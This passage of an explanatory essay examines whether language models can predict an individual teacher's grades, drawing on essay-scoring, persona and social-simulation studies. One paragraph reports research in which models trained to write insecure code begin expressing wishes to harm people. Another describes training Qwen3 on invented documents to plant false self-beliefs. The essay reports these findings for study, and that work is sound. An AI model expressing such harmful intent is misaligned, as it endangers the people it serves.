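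*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) also asked models to judge by a marking scheme. It tested three GPT and three Llama models on more than 5,000 essays by school students and by university students learning English. On one set of school essays, two human markers agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.72. The best model, Llama 3, reached only 0.30 with the same markers, although its marks had a correlation of 0.57 with those of the first marker. As with the five invented essays, the model ranked the essays much better than it marked them.

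The models tended to overrate short, undeveloped essays that kept to the topic, and to mark down well-developed ones for small language errors that people overlooked. The essay on school hours is short, on topic, weak on evidence and free of spelling mistakes, so a model that judged it would probably give it a higher mark than a human marker would. Newer models weren't consistently closer to the human marks than older ones. Stating the student's school year or including two marked examples sometimes helped a little.

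Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model. The table shows the lowest and highest of the three models' results on the remaining assignments. The correlations compare rankings. Degree classes are the broad bands British universities use, such as first class for marks of 70 and above.

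| University | Assignments | Correlation | Same mark | Same degree class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.58–0.67 | 14–32% | 55–62% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.34–0.43 | 10–15% | 34–37% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.43–0.46 | 17–21% | 48–57% |

Averaging the three models didn't reliably beat the best one, because they made similar mistakes. All three were wrong in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Their marks also followed measurable features of the language more closely than human marks did. The average of the three correlated significantly with 20 of 33 such features, and the human marks with 5.

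The models in this study were again judging the work, but some prompts came a little closer to prediction by listing how often markers at that university gave each mark. This information, which is about the markers rather than the essay, reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini but didn't help GPT. The full marking scheme, which describes what a good essay should contain, helped none of the models and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 points.

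### Why a good predictor avoids extreme marks

In the British study, when the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. On average, the models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high.

Avoiding extreme grades is a serious fault in a judge, but a good predictor should do it. Suppose a teacher gives 90 to half the essays of a certain kind and 70 to the other half, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. Predicting 80 every time gives the smallest average squared error, so the model's predictions vary less than the teacher's grades. In general, the standard deviation of the best predictions equals the standard deviation of the actual grades multiplied by the correlation between predictions and grades.

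We can apply this rule roughly to the average of the three models' marks. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, the averaged marks had about 0.52 and 0.70 times the spread of the human marks, but the correlations were 0.39 and 0.48, so the averaged marks were more spread out than a predictor's should have been. They were too close together only at Cambridge, where they had 0.47 times the human spread and a correlation of 0.68. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the averaged marks to match the human spread, the average error rose by more than a point.

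Part of the effect also comes from how researchers measure it. Some of the essays with the lowest human marks got them partly by chance, and almost any second marker would rate those essays higher. To allow for this, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one person's marks and compared the models' marks with the other person's. The models still avoided extreme marks on two of the four sets of essays, but the effect disappeared on one set and reversed on another.

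No single correction works everywhere, either. The models in the British study marked too low on average, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on another study in which AI tools usually marked too high.

### When matching the markers isn't predicting one

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They had GPT and Gemini models mark trial exam essays from Estonia, 781 by ninth-year students and 764 by twelfth-year students. The official marking scheme has nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, and two people had marked every essay. The automated scores were about as good as the human ones and tended to fall within the human range.

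This is encouraging for an exam board, which wants a fair mark and not any particular assessor's mark. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict what a particular person would give. If one assessor gives an essay 12 points and another gives it 18, a model that gives it 15 is within the range of human marks but hasn't predicted either assessor's mark correctly.

Older studies also had models judge essays. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared language models' ratings of 20 student essays on ten criteria with those of 37 German teachers. The models included GPT-4 and o1, which were among OpenAI's best at the time. According to Mathew and colleagues' summary, the GPT models agreed with the teachers more closely than the open models did, but overestimated the quality of the content.

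In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4 graded 60 master's essays with four prompts. Its agreement with the human graders was low, and changing the grading instructions made little difference. If a model's grade hardly changes when the instructions explain what to reward, a description of what Mr. Pruitt rewards may not change it much either, which would make his grades hard to predict. More recent models vary in how much the prompt affects their grading. In the British study, the typical error differed by 3.3 points between Gemini's best and worst prompts, but by only 0.7 points for GPT-5.4.

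Mr. Pruitt cares especially about evidence, so a model also needs to be able to give one quality of an essay more weight without changing the others. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for this ability inside 25 small base models. The models judged 75 answers from a Taiwanese English exam by its official criteria, and seven reached a correlation of at least 0.6 with the human scores. Some language models can therefore judge writing fairly well without post-training.

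On the longer tasks, the researchers found partly separate patterns of activation for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, but these didn't work as separate controls. When they took an essay with deliberately worsened grammar and pushed the activations along the grammar pattern, the score changed about as much as when they used the vocabulary pattern. The matching pattern's advantage was only about 2% of the effect. These models seem to have something closer to a single measure of quality than a set of weights that could be adjusted to suit a teacher. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently.

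### Predicting one person's next mark

Researchers could test whether a model can predict a particular grader's marks by giving it that grader's past marks and asking what mark the grader would give a new essay. Few published studies do this. Some essay-scoring prompts give the model a role to play. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) compares three roles: a teacher's assistant, an educational researcher and a creative writing mentor. But none of these is a real person, so there are no real marks to compare with the model's.

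Scorza, Cassano and Di Blas, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Replicate Human Grading?*, came closer to testing whether a model can predict a particular teacher's grades. A professor at the Politecnico di Milano supplied two sets of scored exam answers, one from 37 students and the other from 43, with six answers per student. There was no written marking scheme. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini some of the scored answers as examples and had them score others. The models' scores moved closer to the professor's as the number of examples increased, especially for middling answers, and were less accurate for the best and worst answers.

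Perhaps the examples helped because they revealed the professor's habits, or perhaps only because they showed what a correct answer to the question looks like. Examples scored by a different professor would help separate these explanations, because they would contain the same sort of answers but not reflect the first professor's habits.

Research on product reviews offers a clearer test of prediction. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) gave eight models five of a person's past ratings of films, books or recipes and asked how the same person would rate a new item. Some prompts contained only the earlier ratings and item descriptions, while others also included the person's written reviews.

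The reviews improved the predicted rankings in all 24 combinations of model and item type. They helped even when the new film was unlike the five earlier ones, so the models weren't just copying the rating of the most similar film. Having the model write an imaginary review before giving its rating helped further, mainly with smaller models. General descriptions of a person's taste were less useful than reviews of particular items. If the same holds for teachers, a few of Mr. Pruitt's marked essays with his comments should help a model more than being told that he wants evidence and seldom gives an A.

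With the reviews, OpenAI's o3 predicted film ratings with a smaller typical error than using the person's average rating. On books and recipes, the models did worse than that average. Most people gave those items the top rating, so there was little variation to predict. An essay study would need the same comparison, because a teacher who gives nearly everyone a B is easy to predict without reading anything.

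Even people predict poorly from short descriptions of a person. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, asked models to predict people's preferences from descriptions of them and found low and inconsistent agreement with the real preferences. Human judges did about as well as the models overall, and worse when the model expressed high certainty, so some of the models' failure probably came from how little the descriptions revealed.

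### The missing experiment

An experiment on essays could work as follows. Twenty teachers mark the same 100 essays, which nobody has published, and write comments on them. For each teacher, the researchers put 40 of the essays into prompts and ask a model to predict the marks on the other 60. They compare five prompts:

| The prompt contains the new essay and | It tests |
|---|---|
| nothing else | how well the model's own judgement predicts the teacher |
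| a short description of the teacher | how much a description helps |
| 40 essays with the teacher's marks | how much the marks reveal |
| the same essays with marks and comments | how much the comments add |
| the same essays with a colleague's marks and comments | whether any marked examples would help as much |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows. If the model predicts Mr. Pruitt's marks no better with essays he marked than with essays Ms. Ortega marked, it has learned something about essays or about teachers in general, but nothing specific to him.

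A model could pass that comparison just by adjusting for how strict Mr. Pruitt is, so the experiment also needs a baseline that makes only this adjustment. Suppose the other teachers give an essay 78 on average, and he usually marks 5 points below them. The baseline predicts 73. If he gives the essay 66 because it relies on a personal anecdote, a model that predicts 67 has learned more about him than his strictness. Essays the teachers disagree about are the most useful here, since a model can do well on the rest by judging the essays themselves.

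The teachers should also mark some of the essays again two months later. The teachers in Hulten's study didn't always repeat their verdicts, and we shouldn't expect a model to predict Mr. Pruitt's mark much better than his earlier mark does. Because he may be inconsistent, the researchers should ask the model for probabilities as well as a single mark. They can then score the model with the penalty used in training.

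A regression fitted to the same 40 essays would be a useful further comparison, since it might predict him equally well.

### What post-training does to the prediction

Apart from the 25 small base models, most of the models in these studies had gone through post-training. The simulator argument is about base models, while a chat assistant answers in a character of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an account of how base models and chat assistants are related, and credits the main idea to earlier writers, including janus and Shanahan and colleagues.

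On this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. This extends the simulator argument to chat models. But when a user asks a chat model about the essay, the model simulates the Assistant, and Mr. Pruitt is someone the Assistant is talking about.

Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests start saying in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into code is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. When the requests in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the models don't start expressing a wish to harm people elsewhere.

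Other evidence comes from the network's activations. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 study of three open models, examines a direction in the activations that represents how much the model resembles its usual assistant character. Marks and colleagues report that the base versions of the models already have this direction, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Post-training therefore appears to position the model among characters the network could already represent. Certain conversations, such as emotional ones, can move the model away from its usual assistant character.

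Marks and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. Some internal features first appear during post-training, and those left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to recognise. The account is also hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained by saying that the network is trying to simulate a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well. Marks and colleagues suggest this explanation for mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

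If the account is right, a chat model may work out what the essay deserves and present that as Mr. Pruitt's grade, because developers train the Assistant to give accurate and useful answers. But a knowledgeable assistant could also be good at predicting other people, just as a literary critic can describe how a character would act without behaving like that character. This would fit the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that post-training made models worse at answering as individuals but often better at estimating how a group would answer.

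### Knowing what someone believes without acting on it

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes a related experiment on whether a post-trained model answering a user is predicting what its assistant character would reply or simply answering. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on invented documents about mistakes that Qwen3 supposedly makes. In one case, the documents stated that Qwen3 wrongly believes a certain enzyme can work without lipoic acid.

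They then asked the model about the enzyme under different system prompts, which are instructions at the start of a conversation. Some identified the model as Qwen, and one identified it as Claude. If the model predicts what its character would say, it should make the mistake as Qwen and avoid it as Claude. If it simply answers the question, it should be correct in both cases, since the documents also state the truth.

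With harmless facts, the model usually made the mistake more often as Qwen than as Claude, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen. With dangerous facts, such as the conditions under which a toxic gas forms, it made the mistake much less often. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model didn't adopt the mistake under any system prompt. Yet in both versions, it could say what Qwen supposedly believed. The researchers had expected a much stronger effect. They concluded that the model is mostly well described as just being Qwen3, though it behaves somewhat like a predictor.

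This conclusion is open to several objections. The researchers point out that the model may have treated "you are Qwen" as an instruction to act like the Qwen in the documents, in which case even the moderate effect would only be the result of following an instruction. They also describe their test with documents in the prompt as crude. A reader raised the opposite objection, that the model might predict its character and then suppress statements it classifies as false, because training had discouraged them. Mistakes would then be rare even though the model was still predicting. The reader suggested testing harmless preferences, such as favourite colours, instead of facts.

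Grades would fit that suggestion well. A C from Mr. Pruitt is a decision, unlike "The enzyme works without lipoic acid," which is false whoever says it, so a habit of avoiding falsehoods would not lead the model to change the grade. Comments in his voice might be a harder test, because developers also train assistants to be considerate, and he may not be.

The experiment also suggests that the wording of the request could matter. Asking "What grade will Mr. Pruitt give?" is like asking what Qwen believes, which the model answered according to the documents. The prompt "You are Mr. Pruitt. Grade this essay" is more like asking about the enzyme itself, and the model often kept its own answer to those questions. This is only an analogy, because the documents described an AI's factual mistakes rather than a person's standards.

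### Measuring the pull of the assistant's own grade

*What would it mean if assistants are privileged* proposes the term "persona dominance" for the possibility that the assistant character comes to affect the model more broadly. If this happened with grading, the Assistant's opinion of an essay would influence even the grades the model gives when playing someone else.

We could look for this by asking the model for its own mark as well as its prediction. Suppose it would give an essay 85, while Mr. Pruitt's marks on very similar essays suggest that he will give it 70. If the model predicts that he will give it 80, its prediction is two-thirds of the way from his record to its own mark:

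(80 − 70) ÷ (85 − 70) = 0.67

It is reasonable for the model's prediction to be influenced somewhat by the grade it would give the essay. Ms. Ortega might also predict Mr. Pruitt's grade by starting from the one she would give and adjusting it for what she knows about him. This is close to what philosophers of mind mean by simulation. When she knows little about him, her own opinion is good evidence of his, since teachers partly agree.

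As she sees more of his marks, she should rely less on her own. The same should be true of the model, and the experiment with 20 teachers could test this by measuring the pull with 5, 20 and 40 marked essays in the prompt, in both the base and post-trained versions of a model. If post-training replaces prediction with the Assistant's judgement, the pull should be stronger in the post-trained version and remain strong even when the prompt contains plenty of evidence that Mr. Pruitt disagrees.

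## Changing one fact in a hypothetical case

A student who got a C may want to know whether one more source would have earned her a B. To answer her, a simulation has to change that one fact about the essay, keep everything else the same and show the resulting grade. The toy grader makes such changes easy, because its user can change Mr. Pruitt's severity and leave everything else alone.

A language model has no setting for severity, so the user can only change it by rewriting the prompt, and the model uses the whole prompt as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. In *Simulators*, janus calls this property "evidential". *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives the example of GPT-3 continuing a Victorian story in which the characters have cell phones. A conventional simulation would add phones to Victorian London and work out the consequences. GPT-3 instead uses the phones as evidence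 that the story is science fiction or a dream sequence, and the characters start discussing whether their world is a dream.

### A late essay

Conditioning means learning that a fact holds and updating every belief connected with it. Intervention means setting one fact directly and leaving its causes as they were. Someone who sees a barometer fall should expect rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain.

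Suppose a prompt mentions an essay by one of Mr. Pruitt's students but doesn't include the text. Half of his students are diligent. They hand in late with probability 0.1, and the others with probability 0.5. Diligent students earn a B or better with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.4. Mr. Pruitt ignores lateness when he grades. For 1,000 such students, the expected numbers are:

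| Students | Late | Late, B or better | On time | On time, B or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 diligent | 50 | 40 | 450 | 360 |
| 500 others | 250 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 140 | 700 | 460 |

If we learn that an essay was late, only the 300 late essays matter. Of these, 140 get a B or better, so the probability of a B or better is 140 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.47. But if we pick a student at random and make the essay late, perhaps by holding it back overnight, the student is no less diligent, so the probability is the same as for the whole class, 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60.

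Both figures are weighted averages over kinds of student, like Nardo's average over kinds of teacher:

learning that the essay was late: 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.47

making a random essay late: 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.60

If all we know about a real essay is that it came in late, 0.47 is the better prediction. But such predictions can mislead someone who uses them to find out what lateness does. In this example, lateness has no effect on the chance of a B. A researcher might give a model two prompts that differ only in the words "late" and "on time". A perfect predictor would answer 0.47 and 0.66 (460 ÷ 700), and the researcher would wrongly conclude that lateness lowers the chance of a B by 19 percentage points.

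The same mistake can mislead an individual student. If a student hands in her essay late, she may wonder whether being on time would have improved her chance. It would still have been 0.47, because meeting the deadline wouldn't have made her essay better. A model given the same description with "late" changed to "on time" would predict 0.66, which is the chance for a typical punctual student.

Conditioning can also exaggerate a real effect. If Mr. Pruitt did punish lateness, and being late lowered every student's chance of a B or better by 10 points, the two prompts would give 0.37 and 0.66. The apparent penalty would be 29 points, nearly three times the true one.

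### What the essay itself settles

In this example, lateness helps predict the grade only because it is evidence of the student's diligence, and diligence affects the grade only through the essay. A predictor that can read the essay therefore gains nothing from knowing that it was late.

Suppose that essays are either strong or weak, and that Mr. Pruitt gives a B or better to 90% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones. Diligent students write strong essays seven times in eight, and other students three times in eight, so their probabilities of getting a B or better are 0.8 and 0.4, as before. Suppose also that a one-line summary of the essay is favourable for 80% of strong essays and 20% of weak ones. The table gives the probability of a B or better.

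| What the prompt contains | We learn it was late | We make it late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the essay's quality | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| A favourable summary | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| The full text of a strong essay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The grading prompt from the first section includes the whole essay, so it is less prone to this problem than a prompt that only describes the essay. Some of the gap could remain if Mr. Pruitt knows his students and reads careless students' essays less charitably. Mentioning lateness might also change what the model predicts about Mr. Pruitt himself. People seldom write down facts that make no difference, so a record that mentions a late essay may well come from a teacher who takes off points for lateness. To prevent this inference, the prompt should state that he doesn't take off points for it.

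All of these figures assume a perfect predictor. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that language models don't reliably update their predictions as probability theory requires. She cites tests by Falck and others in which models generated data, then predicted again with those data in the prompt. The predictions of GPT-4 and two open models drifted, even though invented data, like invented comments from Mr. Pruitt, contain no new information. So we can't count on a real model to give 0.47 when the prompt describes an essay as late, or 0.60 when it describes an intervention.

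### Prices that change the shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem in simulated shopping. They described 40 supermarket products to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether the customer would buy each one at prices from zero to twice the normal price. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans with the same question, and these people were less willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated customers' willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

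To see why, they had the model fill in details the prompt left out. When the product cost more, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. These prices rise together in ordinary shopping data. But an experimenter who raises one price leaves the competitor's price alone and can't change what the customer paid last month.

Gui and Toubia write the two questions in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(purchase | price) is the probability of a purchase when the price happens to have a certain value, and P(purchase | do(price)) is the probability when someone sets the price to that value. They call a prompt that only states the price ambiguous, because it can be read as either question. They point out that a better model can't fix this, because one answer can't be right for both questions when their answers differ.

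Stating more of the facts that should stay the same can reduce this problem, but it can also introduce new errors. Describing the customer's age, income and so on improved the simulated demand curve but didn't fully correct it. When the researchers also stated the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and refused it whenever it cost more, although real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30 in twelve stages. The predictions improved at first and then got worse, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to anything the prompt mentioned.

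The late essay has the same trade-off. Adding "she is a diligent student" to both versions of the prompt would stop lateness from changing the model's estimate of the student's diligence. But it might make the predicted grade depend more on her reputation than Mr. Pruitt's grades do when he marks a pile of essays at home.

Gui and Toubia had more success when they described the experiment in the prompt. They stated that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the others. This reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. The description may not account for all of the improvement, because they also addressed the model as an expert on customer behaviour instead of telling it to be a customer.

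We can do something similar for the essay by saying how it came to be late. If the school's server failed and every essay arrived a day late, diligent students were as likely to be late as the others. The lateness is no longer evidence about the student, and ordinary conditioning gives 0.60. A language model can therefore answer a question about an intervention by treating the prompt as evidence, if the prompt describes the intervention.

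### Checking that the person hasn't changed

The user often doesn't know which unstated facts have changed. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out. In its opening example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching programs. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may start replying like a serious athlete. The other coach speaks more generally, and the model may reply like someone less active. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated man "user drift". If he is happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or this version of the man may be easier to please.

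Lin and colleagues check for drift by asking about things that the intervention can't affect. In one experiment, simulated survey respondents read one of two leading statements before answering a political question. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked about traits such as race and citizenship, which a leading statement can't change in a real person. In every model family they tested, the answers differed depending on which statement the respondents had read, though by varying amounts. In a test with film recommendations, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift. The researchers had expected those models to be the worst at inferring unstated context, so drift may be a side effect of this useful ability.

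A good check would be to ask the model for the student's grade last year, which handing in this essay late can't change. In our example, a perfect predictor would put the probability that the student is diligent at 0.167 after a late essay and 0.643 after a punctual one. If last year's grade depended on diligence, the model's answer would change too, and the researcher would know that the two prompts describe different students.

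To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues had the model supply more details about each person, then fixed those details in both conditions and reran the experiment. General details such as region, income and education initially made the drift worse for several models in the survey experiment. Answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it, though hardly at all for one model in the recommendation tests. The estimated effects changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates. For Mr. Pruitt's students, fixing past essays and grades should therefore reduce drift more than fixing age or home town.

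*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be careful with general descriptions. If a prompt states someone's race, the model may produce text typical of people in that group, or text typical of blog posts about race. The paper recommends using richer material from the individual, such as long interviews.

### Comparing simulations with real experiments

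Researchers can test response to change directly when a real experiment has already measured it. In such an experiment, the experimenters randomly choose which participants receive a treatment, such as a persuasive message, so the treated and untreated groups differ in little else. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, showed it the material from each condition and compared the simulated answers across conditions. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The version later published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social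 Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and also reports a strong correlation.

Predictions can correlate highly with real results and still contain a consistent error, as with the five essays in the last section. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. The model was good at identifying which of two messages would work better, but a reader who took its numbers literally would overestimate the effects of both. User drift could cause this exaggeration, as the lateness example shows, but so could other faults in the simulated answers.

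The correlations were also lower on a second collection of 15 very large studies that went beyond ordinary surveys, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Anthis and colleagues note that the correlations were low for field experiments, which measure what people do in real settings, and for differences in effects between demographic groups.

GPT-4 had similar trouble with such differences in an earlier test. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 154 psychology experiments with the model in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but, according to *The AI interviewer*, only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, it would be an interaction if an extra source helped a weak essay more than a strong one.

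Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used a GPT model to predict the results of economics field experiments without simulating the participants. They described each experiment to the model and asked it to choose among the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly for 78% of 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, or about 50% for someone who ruled out "no relationship" because journals prefer to publish effects.

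The average hides large differences between conclusions. When Chen and colleagues repeated each question, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. It had particular difficulty with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A user could therefore get the same answer ten times and have no warning that it was wrong.

Groups add another complication, because people influence one another. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o discuss foreign-policy decisions and compared their responses with those of people in a 2022 study. One experiment described the same response to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In some groups all members had equal status, and in others a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The simulated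 and human effects went in the same direction in five of six group comparisons, and the simulations matched the human findings in all three experiments with individuals.

That is encouraging, but six comparisons are few. Random guesses would match the human direction in at least five of the six about 11% of the time (7 ÷ 64). The human results also appeared two years before GPT-4o, so the model may have learned about them in training.

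### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Most researchers who use simulated participants have no real experiment to compare them with, so they check whether the answers look realistic. The invented scores below show how this check can mislead.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Simulation A | 61 | 62 | 1 |
| Simulation B | 54 | 58 | 4 |

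Simulation A is much closer to the real scores in both conditions, but it shows only a quarter of the real effect. Simulation B is 6 points too low in both conditions, so the errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and it gets the effect right.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how much this matters using a real experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate-related interventions or none. Three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and environmental action, all on 100-point scales.

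The models' predictions for individuals were nearly as accurate as those of two regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But the models' errors in the treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at roughly 9 points compared with 4. The simulated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a rank correlation of 0.10).

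Li and Ji also chose prompts by testing them on people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Prompts that included examples from similar respondents produced the most realistic answers, but they made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points.

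Part of the problem was that the models linked action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.39 in the answers from OpenAI's model but only 0.11 among the real participants, since many people who worry about the climate do little about it. Li and Ji then rewrote some of the interventions to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

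A simulation can also respond to change more accurately while its account of why people act becomes less realistic. Another prompt had the models reason from a psychological theory in which values lead to beliefs and beliefs lead to action. This raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, much further from the human figure, but reduced the errors in the simulated effects in eight of the nine combinations.

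Predicting a hundred of Mr. Pruitt's grades correctly therefore wouldn't show that the model can advise a student. Like the regression, it might have learned that essays with more sources come from stronger students. To test the advice, a researcher could add a relevant source to a randomly chosen half of a set of essays, have Mr. Pruitt mark them all, and compare the difference in marks between the two halves with the model's prediction.

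### Simulated participants or knowledge of studies

A model could predict an experiment's result well by working out how each participant would react, or by relying on how similar experiments usually turn out. A psychologist who has read a hundred studies of persuasion can guess the result of the next one without imagining any of the participants, and language models are trained on far more studies than that.

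In the simplest case, the model's training data includes the result. Aher and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that a simulated experiment should use a study absent from the training data, and they wrote new materials for three of their four classic experiments. New wording prevents a model from repeating old answers, but the model can still use the finding. A model trained on descriptions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give what they thought were electric shocks, can predict obedience in a new scenario too.

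Studies whose results were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained are a better test, because the model can't have recalled them. In the *Nature* version of their research, Hewitt and colleagues report that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the end of GPT-4's training data.

More recently, Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Half of the best model's forecasts were within 0.054 standard deviations of the real effect. Given the spread of essay grades that Brimi found among teachers, this would be about half a point. The average error was larger, at 0.093, because some forecasts missed by much more.

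Many real effects are small, so a forecast of zero would often be close. Vivalt therefore compared the models with two simple rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that always predicts the average effect in the other papers. The models did substantially better than both. They must have used something about the particular treatments, because neither memory nor a general idea of how large effects tend to be can explain this result.

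But models don't need to simulate participants to make these forecasts. Vivalt asked for the effects directly, as Chen and colleagues asked for conclusions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) also had GPT-4 forecast results directly. Its forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts. Models can even do this when there is no person's answer to imitate. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions about the brain. The models scored 81% and neuroscientists scored 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

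Madden thinks that models predict the results of experiments by interpolating between patterns in the text they were trained on, and she doubts that this gives them a general account of human motives. Defenders of simulation can reply that what a model learns about people carries over to new studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from past experiments, drawn from a collection of 210. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% more closely. This result is consistent with both views, because a large enough set of patterns in how people answer is also a kind of knowledge about people.

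The form of the question also doesn't show whether a model is simulating the participants. If a model is asked to play them one by one, it may recognise the treatment and give the answers that such studies usually report. It may also use the same internal processes to forecast the effect directly as it would to play a participant.

Predicting how a change affects different teachers' grading is a more discriminating test. A model can use general knowledge about grading to predict that adding a source will raise marks on average. To predict that the source will gain 6 points from Mr. Pruitt and 1 from Ms. Ortega, it must also use what the prompt says about each of them. Existing evidence suggests that models do worst on predictions of this kind, such as interactions and differences between demographic groups.

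## Situations unlike those in the training data

Adding a source to an essay changes one detail of a situation that teachers face every week. A user can also ask about cases that hardly resemble anything the model has read, such as an essay graded under a rule that nobody has used.

An explicit simulation works in a new situation if its rules still hold there. The falling-ball program works on the Moon once its value for gravity is lowered, because things fall by the same law there. It fails for a feather on Earth because its rule ignores the air, and smaller time steps don't fix that. A learned predictor works in a new situation if it has learned a pattern that still holds. This is harder to check, because nobody wrote the pattern down and many patterns can fit the same data.

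Imagine a network that learns to predict landing times from thousands of balls dropped on Earth. Two formulas fit the data equally well:

time = √(height ÷ 5)

time = √(2 × height ÷ gravity)

The two formulas always agree on Earth, where gravity is about 10 metres per second squared. On the Moon, where it is about 1.6, the first formula predicts that an object dropped from 20 metres will fall for 2 seconds, and the second predicts 5. More drops on Earth could therefore never show which formula the network had learned.

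Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give another. If people with $20 give between $6 and $9, a language model will match them when its prompt tells it to pick a number at random from that range. It may match them just as well when the prompt tells it to be "self-interested but fair". With only $5 to divide, the first prompt makes no sense, but the second still works. More data from the $20 game wouldn't reveal this difference, so researchers have to test the prompts on another game.

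### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance between them. His law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as a falling apple.

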